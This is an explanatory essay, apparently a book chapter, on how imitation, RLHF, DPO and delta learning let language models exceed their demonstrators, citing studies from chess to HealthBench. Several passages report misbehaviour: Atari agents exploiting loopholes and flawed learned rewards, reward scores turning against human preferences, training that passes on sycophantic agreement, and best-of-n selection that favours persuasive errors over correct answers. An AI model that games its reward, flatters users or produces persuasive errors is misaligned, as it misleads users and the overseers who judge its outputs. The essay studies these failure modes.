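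A small set of features makes shortcuts easier to find, since a developer can read the weights, but it also limits what the policy can learn. Wiliński and colleagues show that their discriminator gives the policy no further signal once the policy and the demonstrations match on the averages of the features, their squares and their pairwise products. With eight features, that is 44 averages, and two sets of responses could match on all of them but differ in factual accuracy.

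Other researchers have tried to keep the discriminator from learning who wrote the text. Wiliński and colleagues describe Inverse-RLignment, which trains the discriminator to separate the SFT model's outputs from the original model's, without showing it the expert's own text. They also describe VARL, in which discriminators given whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those given summarised features were more stable.

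### How imitation can beat every demonstrator

Demonstrations limit performance more for some kinds of skill than for others. A policy that matches its demonstrators exactly performs at their average level, mistakes included, but there are ways to remove mistakes without knowing anything the demonstrators didn't.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show with chess that a model can outperform the people it imitates. They trained three small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in records of human games. The first was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating close to 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95%, so the first model was far better than anyone whose games it was trained on.

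The improvement appeared only at low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely outputs. At 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature 1, a perfect imitator of several experts can't beat the best of them if each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. At low temperature, the model instead picks the move that the players as a group choose most often. This amounts to a vote, which can filter out weak players' blunders because they blunder in different ways.

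In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, though the gain exceeded five points in some positions. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among the players, and it helps most where a single mistake decides the game.

Suppose many people answer the same questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that copies them at temperature 1 is also right 60% of the time. At low temperature it gives the most common answer, which is in effect a vote among the writers. Even if every mistaken writer gives the same wrong answer, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 writers and 98% with 101. If the wrong answers vary, fewer writers are needed for the same accuracy.

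Now suppose some errors are shared. On 80% of the questions, each writer is right 70% of the time. On the other 20%, a popular misconception leaves each writer right only 20% of the time. The writers' overall accuracy is still 60%. With enough writers, the low-temperature model is right on every question in the first group and wrong on every question in the second, for a total of 80%. Adding more writers would not help, and on the questions with a misconception, the vote lowers accuracy from 20% to zero.

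The third chess model fits this pattern, as it did not exceed 1500, the top rating in its data. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less in the same position. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Players rated 1500 may all fail to see something that players rated 2000 see.

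### Choosing an expert and combining skills

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill denoising and add two others. They invented a world of people, places and relations, and had simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, write about it. Denoising worked even with very poor experts. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. The correct answer could be the most common one even if far fewer than half of the experts gave it, because their errors were scattered across different wrong answers.

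Skill selection can succeed where voting fails, because it depends on which experts choose to write about which topics. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, which averages to 60% on an even mixture of questions. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that copies them is right 84% of the time, even at temperature 1. The chess theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that experts are equally likely to answer any question, and under that assumption the model would be right only 60% of the time.

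In the experiments, individual experts knew as little as 1% of the facts, but a model trained on text from enough of them was almost perfectly accurate, provided that they wrote mostly about what they knew. This is a reason for developers to let annotators choose their prompts, or to assign prompts by expertise.

The last form, skill generalisation, is the only one in which the model answers questions that none of its experts could. One expert might know who composed a song and another where that composer was born, but neither could say where the song's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combined facts, each within one expert's knowledge. It learned the separate facts almost perfectly. On combinations that spanned two experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guesses based on which words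 tend to occur together. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%.

Demonstration datasets for language models meet these conditions only in part. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, enough for their independent errors to cancel out, but they worked from the same guidelines and may have shared many habits. Such datasets also often have just one response per prompt, so any vote depends on the model generalising across similar prompts. This could still work, since most chess positions after the opening are unique too. With a single demonstrator, as in DITTO, low temperature can remove only that person's random errors. Shared errors and consistent personal ones remain, and a reward fitted to the same demonstrations would favour them.

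Denoising and selection can only yield answers that someone has already given, so neither can produce D in the four-response example. At low temperature, a model that imitates the writers gives C every time, which is better than their average and equal to their best. The model could produce D by generalising if D combined ideas that different people had written separately. Zhang and colleagues say their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework.

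## How comparisons take a model past its examples

Comparisons can teach a policy to produce responses that people cannot write, like D in the four-response example, through selection or extrapolation. In selection, the policy occasionally produces a response better than people write, a judge picks it out, and training makes such responses common. In extrapolation, the difference between two mediocre responses shows how to improve, and training continues in that direction beyond both.

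Selection can only choose among responses that the policy already samples, while extrapolation can reach responses that nobody has sampled or judged. This makes extrapolation more powerful but harder to control.

### How much selection gains

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n sampling. Suppose the quality of the policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the judge's scores are also normal and have a correlation of ρ with quality. A response that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρs standard deviations above average, because the rest of its score is noise. Choosing the highest of n scores therefore gives

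expected gain = ρ × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

| Samples | Gain with a perfect judge (ρ = 1) | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of the policy's own quality. They are proportional to ρ but grow slowly with n, so a perfect judge achieves a larger gain with 16 samples than a judge with ρ = 0.5 does with 1,000.

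If SFT has taught the policy to match its demonstrators exactly in average quality and variability, a gain of 0.88 raises its average above about 81% of their demonstrations. The developer can then train the policy on the selected responses and repeat the process. Two rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-256 if the judge always gives the same response the same score and the policy learns the distribution of selected responses exactly. The two rounds need only 32 samples per prompt, although the second adds less than the first.

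In the example, D's reward is 4.2 standard deviations above the policy's average. Suppose the judge's score is the true reward plus enough normal noise to bring ρ down to 0.5. D appears in 28% of batches of 16 samples, and the judge selects it in about 20% of all batches. This selection raises the average true reward from 0.44 to about 1.2. The formula predicts only 0.97 because it assumes that quality is normally distributed, which would make a response as good as D appear less than once in 80,000 samples.

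After training on these selections, the policy would write D about 20% of the time, and 97% of the next batches would contain it. This works even if nobody can write D, but the judge must be able to recognise it, which is not always possible. Selection has almost no effect on C because C is too rare.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Reinforcement learning selects gradually, raising the probability of the policy's higher-scoring samples a little at a time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test on language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They followed the standard three steps, with about 65,000 comparisons. Their demonstrations were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

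People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters' summaries came close to matching them, at 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons reached about 70%, partly because it wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered that figure to about 65%.

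The posters' summaries were easy to beat, however. Most posters were probably writing casually, and labellers gave the highest rating to only 23% of their summaries, compared with 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on the comparisons and could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for a fair test. The experiment shows that comparisons can take a model past the demonstrations it was trained on, but leaves open whether they would have taken it past careful demonstrations by the same labellers.

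Selection also helped only up to a point. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, people's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with people's preferences. In the formula above, ρ depends on which responses the judge is scoring, and once it turns negative, choosing the highest-scoring response makes the result worse.

### The claim in the Llama 2 paper

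Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) posits that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons, is fundamentally what lets language models outperform human annotators at certain tasks. According to the paper, SFT limits a model to the writing ability of its most skilled annotators. During reinforcement learning, the model may write things that even the best annotators would not, but people can still judge them, much as people who are not artists can appreciate art.

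This is a hypothesis, which the paper supports by citing two outside studies. The paper does not compare its final model's responses with its annotators' own. The closest evidence comes from before the comparison stage, when the researchers examined 180 examples and found that the SFT model's samples were often competitive with what annotators had written, so imitation alone had brought the model close to the annotators' level. That finding led Meta to shift its annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons, and it collected 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million comparisons in total.

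The training itself is an example of selection. For each prompt, the largest model generated several responses, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. As they drew more samples, the best score rose while the median stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the best responses the model could already produce. Selection could also make the model lose abilities. One version, trained only on the previous version's best samples, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data largely fixed this.

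### Learning from attempts of different quality

Extrapolation starts from a ranking of responses that differ in quality. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applies it to ranked demonstrations with a method called T-REX. A network assigns a reward to each state of a game, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its states. T-REX fits the network to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, then trains a new agent on the learned reward.

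Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, T-REX needs a reward that explains why some attempts are better than others. For instance, if the better attempts get further through a level, the learned reward may increase with distance, and an agent trained on it can then get further than any demonstration did.

In T-REX's main Atari tests, each set of demonstrations came from a program at 12 stages of learning the game, ranked by true score. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for a supplied ranking with a method called D-REX. It first trains an imitator on unranked demonstrations, then has the imitator play with different amounts of randomness in its actions. The resulting play is ranked on the assumption that more randomness means worse play, and T-REX is applied to that ranking.

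| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

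T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. D-REX did so in six of its seven games and in two simulated robot tasks. These scores are averages over many episodes for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

The direction a model learns from comparisons can be wrong. In Pong, the reward learned by T-REX favoured long games with no clear winner, and in Hero the agent scored nothing. The enormous scores in Q\*bert are not good evidence of extrapolation. The T-REX agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and its learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

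T-REX also worked with less tidy data. Given correctly ranked recordings of novice human players, it beat the best player in three of five games. When crowd workers ranked the program's attempts instead, 63% to 88% of their pairwise rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

D-REX fits the rule that demonstrations alone cannot take a model past the demonstrator, even though nobody compares anything. Its ranking comes from the assumption that random actions make play worse, and the demonstrations do not contain that information.

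### When a learned reward is good enough

The D-REX paper also gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. The true reward is the learned reward plus an error, and the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most one. Theorem 1 guarantees that the trained policy beats the demonstrations' average return if

J* − J_demo > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

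J* is the best possible return, J_demo is the demonstrations' average return, and γ is the discount factor. The term ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's average features are from the optimal policy's, and ‖ε‖ is the learned reward's largest error on any state. If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, the guarantee holds even if ε_Φ is dropped.

In the four-response example, each response is a single step, so γ is zero. The best response is worth 3, and people's responses average 1.75. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy is certain to beat that average if every response's learned reward is off by less than 0.625. Better demonstrators leave less room for error. If people always wrote C, every error would have to be below 0.5 for the same guarantee.

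The condition is hard to meet because it covers every response, including those no annotator has compared. A reward fitted to demonstrations alone may not meet it. Proposition 1 gives an example with three actions, in which the expert always takes the first and the second is far worse than the third. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others fits the expert's choices perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish the second from the third. If the first action became unavailable, an agent with this reward would have no reason to avoid the second. Ranking all three actions removes the tie by placing the third above the second.

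When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights that would reverse it. According to Corollary 1, each random comparison halves the remaining ambiguity about the reward, so eliminating a share x of the wrong weights takes log₂(1/(1 − x)) comparisons. Seven would eliminate 99%, and ten 99.9%.

This is too optimistic, because the proof assumes that a random comparison is equally likely to rule out any wrong set of weights. Weights close to the true ones rank nearly every pair the same way, so random comparisons seldom rule them out. With two features and comparisons in random directions, the expected share of possible weight directions left after k error-free comparisons is 1/(k + 1). Ten comparisons would leave about 9%, whereas the corollary gives 0.1%. To keep halving the ambiguity, the developer has to choose pairs that the remaining reward functions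 rank differently.

### Training a strong model on weak responses

Language models can also learn from the difference between two responses that are both worse than their own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the quality gap within each pair can be enough for preference training to improve a model, even when SFT on the better response would make it worse.

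In their simplest experiment, the researchers measured quality by counting bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per response, and they trained it on responses with fewer.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
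| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards its examples. DPO moved it away from both the rejected and the chosen response, in the direction from the rejected one to the chosen one. The controls in the last two rows show that the direction of the preference caused the increase.

By this measure, the model with 81 headings is a success, even though it had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading and is broken by any sensible standard. The pairs showed that three headings are better than two, which fits a reward that peaks at six as well as one that keeps rising, and the learned reward keeps rising. The formula for the KL-penalised policy shows how small preferences can have such large effects. If each extra heading adds 1 to the reward and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of each number of headings over the number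 just below it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The result is also a partial exception to the coverage argument. The model almost certainly never wrote a response with 81 headings before training, and no annotator had to see one. DPO can still lead the model to write one because responses share parameters, but nobody has checked whether such responses are good.

Training on comparisons of real quality gave smaller but more useful gains. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed responses from models near or above the level of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. SFT on the remaining preferred responses lowered the average benchmark score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

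They then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The original data used responses from models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. For the replacement, they used no judge and always labelled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's.

| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | Instruction following | School mathematics |
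|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, which wrote the preferred responses | 57.5 | 64.0 | 77.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| The same, with DPO on Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| The same, with DPO on the original data | 63.0 | 80.4 | 84.2 |

The small Qwen models were strong in some areas. The 3-billion-parameter one scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, while the Tülu model scored 31.2 before DPO and 42.6 after it. The Tülu model's gain could be ordinary learning from a stronger teacher. Instruction following is better evidence for extrapolation, because the Tülu model was already ahead of Qwen and moved further ahead. Even there, the method may have made the Tülu model more reliable at using abilities it already had.

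A larger quality gap between the two responses in a pair produced a better model, up to a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But two combinations made the Tülu model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from another strong model, with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

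*Olmo 3* (2025) used the method in a full training recipe. Further SFT on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model hurt the model, but training it with DPO to prefer those responses to ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved its mathematics and coding. DPO also provided a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than SFT alone.

### How the errors cancel

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. A student model sorts inputs into two classes, and two teachers, which may both be worse than the student, label the same inputs. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' parameter vectors, scaled to the same length.

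Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the correct ones, so that α = 1 means perfect accuracy. The student can improve, given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, if

(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

The left side is the gap between the teachers, multiplied by a term that shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small.

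Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 56%, which corresponds to α of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If all three make unrelated errors, the condition holds in a large enough space, but training improves the student's accuracy by at most about 0.02 percentage points. With too much training, the student learns the teachers' errors and its accuracy falls towards 52%.

If both teachers instead err in the same direction, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error, and the student's accuracy rises to about 92%. This may be why pairs from one model family work well, since the smaller and larger models probably share many mistakes and habits. The theorem covers only this simple classifier, and experiments would have to show whether language models behave similarly.

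### Follow-up experiments

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the idea on mathematical reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter model. In one dataset, they marked solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model as preferred over those from a 3-billion-parameter model, without checking any answers. In another, they marked correct solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 as preferred over incorrect ones. DPO gave similar gains with both. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the model worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's improved it. Using a stronger model for the preferred solutions made little difference in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and programming, which were not in the training data.

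Lee and colleagues also tested whether the pairs helped only because the preferred solution had the right answer. With pairs drawn from a single model, they tried all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The average mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may instead come from preference training on mathematics in general, whichever solution is preferred.

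Several weak differences can be more useful than one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained a separate small set of additional weights on each pair of generators, then merged the sets. Merging three sets raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 79.3. The best single pair reached 77.2, and training on all the data together reached 74.9.

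Sun and colleagues also report a failure with ZeroSearch, which trains models to look up information using a simulated search engine. When they preferred its 7-billion-parameter model to its 3-billion-parameter one, the Qwen model's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, fell by 1.3 points. A second family, SSRL, gave a similar result. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained on simulations of different difficulty and so had learned different things. If so, the models' errors would not cancel as they did in the classifier example.

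### Everything that separates the two generators

A quality gap is never the only difference between two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature unrelated to quality, such as bullet points. If the preferred model uses it in a share p of its responses and the rejected model in a share q, someone who saw only that feature could guess which response was preferred with accuracy

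½ + ½ |p − q|

Suppose the preferred responses all come from one model, which uses bullet points 70% of the time, and the rejected ones all come from another, which uses them 30% of the time. Choosing the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then picks the preferred response 70% of the time. More data from the same two models would not lower this accuracy, so a model trained with DPO can keep learning to write bullet points. When the responses come from many models and the judge looks only at quality, the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the preference less accurately.

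Experiments by Curci and colleagues challenge the match with Tülu 3. They trained six models on an existing dataset with responses from many generators and a language model judge, and each model's average score rose. When they replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of Qwen generators, three of the models got worse, and the others stayed level or gained much less. The original dataset was designed for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and raised its average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Geng and colleagues had matched judged data on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so the method seems to depend heavily on the models involved. For most of the six models, adding more generators recovered part of the loss even without a judge.

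The unwanted difference can also be one of character. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that delta learning can pass on a tendency to agree with users, even when the training pairs have nothing to do with agreement. Fresh comparisons would quickly correct an obvious problem, such as a model writing 81 headings, but they may not correct excessive agreement, because annotators may like it.

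## When judging an output is easier than writing one

A policy trained on comparisons can outperform its annotators only if they can recognise responses better than their own. In the four-response example they can, because they pick D as the best response even though they never write it. The generation–verification gap is how much easier it is to judge a response than to produce an equally good one.

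The idea that judging an output is easier than writing one covers two claims, either of which could be true without the other. People may be able to rank answers that they could not have written, and neural networks may need fewer examples to learn to score answers than to learn to write them.

### What a reward model can add to its own training data

The claim about networks would explain why the standard pipeline, which first trains a reward model, usually produces better policies than DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This has long been a puzzle because the reward model should give no advantage: by the data processing inequality, it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it. Sampling from the policy adds no information either, because the reward model labels the samples.

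Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both routes lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards. They then came as close to those conditions as they could, using Pythia models and the Reddit summarisation task. In the offline version, DPO trained the policy on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. Both versions used the same human data, starting model and settings.

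The online version still won, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training with no new human labels even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before proposing their own.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
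| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Both versions used the same penalty, and the difference remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when one policy had written all the data |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar text, which needs explaining too |

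Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these explanations may contribute, but they hypothesize that the rule for scoring a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, and that networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. They compare this to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than choosing the right direction at every junction. Fitting a reward model finds a simple scoring rule, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple rule. DPO searches all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple rule.

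The difference is clearest one token at a time. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to score each possible next token, and the ideal score takes every possible ending into account:

score of the next token = log Σ exp r(finished response)

The sum runs over every way to finish the response after that token. Computing the policy from the reward therefore requires solving a planning problem, and DPO has to learn the solution from the comparisons alone.

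If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1%. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A model can score summaries perfectly by this metric only if it knows the references, in which case it could write them out. Online training brought no improvement in this test, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

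Both tests also changed other things. Two-word summaries can't vary as much across 25 samples, and a reward model without access to the references may score summaries too inaccurately to help any policy. But other evidence fits the hypothesis. Reward models much smaller than the policy identified good summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, as we would expect if the scoring rule is simple.

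The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. On the summarisation task, however, online training stayed 10 to 12 points ahead as the researchers varied the amount of data.

### Learning to judge without learning to write

A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. Such models tend to rank new responses less accurately than explicit reward models, which have a separate scoring layer. This may be because an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is harder.

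Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this explanation is wrong. The probability of a correct response need only rise by a factor of e^(δ/β) for an implicit reward model to score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. With β = 1 and a margin of 3, which corresponds to winning 95% of comparisons, the factor is about 20. A correct response that starts with a probability of one in a million can therefore win nearly all its comparisons while the policy still writes it only about 20 times in a million.

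An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed that a model can learn to judge outputs without learning to produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every network. A billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. When asked to produce routes, the implicit model never produced a valid one, even for networks in its training data.

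Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker rankings of implicit reward models to wording instead. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of alternatives, even those with the same meaning. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer a few sentences expressing agreement to a few expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit reward models ranked every pair correctly, while implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. When the subject changed, and not just the wording, implicit reward models did as well as explicit ones or better.

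This removes one of Swamy and colleagues' supporting arguments, since they had attributed the lower accuracy of implicit reward models to the difficulty of learning to write. It does not affect their tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L. The Hamiltonian experiment is itself an example of the gap between judging and writing, since the model judged routes almost perfectly but never produced a valid one. Selecting among its own routes therefore could not have improved it.

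### Measuring the gap in fiction

Routes and summaries are fairly easy to score, but readers often disagree about short fiction. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap between judging and writing in short fiction. They had a model write N stories for a prompt, compare every pair and choose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen story better than a single draw more than half the time, even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N, and at every N it was larger for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model than a 4-billion-parameter one.

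With two samples, the expected gain in quality has a simple form:

gain = average difference in quality × judge's skill

The judge's skill is how often it picks the better response, minus 50%, with pairs that differ more in quality counting for more. Suppose two stories differ by 10 points on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, whatever the difference. The gain from selection is then 10 × 0.2, or 2 points. The gain is zero if the stories are equally good or the judge is guessing. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, selection makes the result 1 point worse. Motwani and colleagues also prove that a small, idealised step of reinforcement learning on the judge's preferences improves average quality in proportion to this gain.

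The 4-billion-parameter model was then trained on the preferences of a frozen copy of itself, without human labels or a stronger teacher. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. Training also raised the model's win rate from 12.1% to 40.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 1.8% to 27.9% against a 14-billion-parameter one.

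So the small model could already recognise better stories than it usually wrote. The experiment did not compare its stories with any written by the annotators, and the trained model still lost most comparisons with larger models from the same family.

### Doctors who prefer the model's answers

The best evidence about people comes from medicine, where doctors have both written answers and judged them. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test based on health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors working alone scored lowest in the tests with models from September 2024, but they could improve those models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors without any editing.

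Editing falls between writing and judging. In 2024, doctors who could not write answers as good as the model's from scratch could still improve the model's answers, and the edited answers would have made good demonstrations. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models being tested, scored the answers, though it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

OpenAI later built a harder version, HealthBench Professional, in which about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when running in that product. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

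OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context it needed.

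OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the panel rated answers without measuring patient outcomes. If the panel was right, physicians can recognise answers that are better than the ones their colleagues write with unlimited time. On an average question, the model would then learn little from such physicians' demonstrations, but their comparisons might still be useful.

Training needs comparisons between answers from the same model, and a physician who can tell a model's answer from a colleague's may not be able to say which of two such answers is better. The panel's result shows that physicians no longer write better answers than the model. To find out whether they can still judge its answers, a developer would have to give them pairs of those answers and check their choices against something more reliable, such as the consensus of a specialist panel or what later happened to the patient.

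### Professional work of other kinds

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI applied the same approach to tasks from 44 occupations that take professionals seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, a research group, an expert in the field ranks two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a professional. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original tests, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. In later results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

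The experts may have been judging presentation as well as substance. *GDPval* notes that graders often consider style, format and aesthetics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text. Tasks that call for slides also differ from plain-text tasks in other ways, so the model may have been better at the slide tasks themselves. Either way, a reward model trained on such judgements would learn to score good formatting higher.

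Models did less well when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard they expect of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newer versions of both, and none met the standard for an employee.

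Epoch's staff can therefore still write better demonstrations than the best models can, at least when the work depends on context the model has to gather for itself. Physicians apparently can no longer do this for many health questions, so a developer cannot assume that experts in general are better or worse than the model.

### When the judge's mistakes become the target

A judge who is usually right can still make training worse. Suppose a policy gives a correct answer 70% of the time, an obvious error 25% of the time and a persuasive error 5% of the time. The judge always rejects obvious errors but prefers a persuasive error to a correct answer. The developer samples several answers and keeps the judge's favourite.

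| Samples | Correct answer chosen | Persuasive error chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

Selection helps at first because it removes the obvious errors. After that, more samples mainly give the policy more chances to produce an output that the judge overrates. This can happen without any intentional deception, and the judge's score never falls as samples are added.

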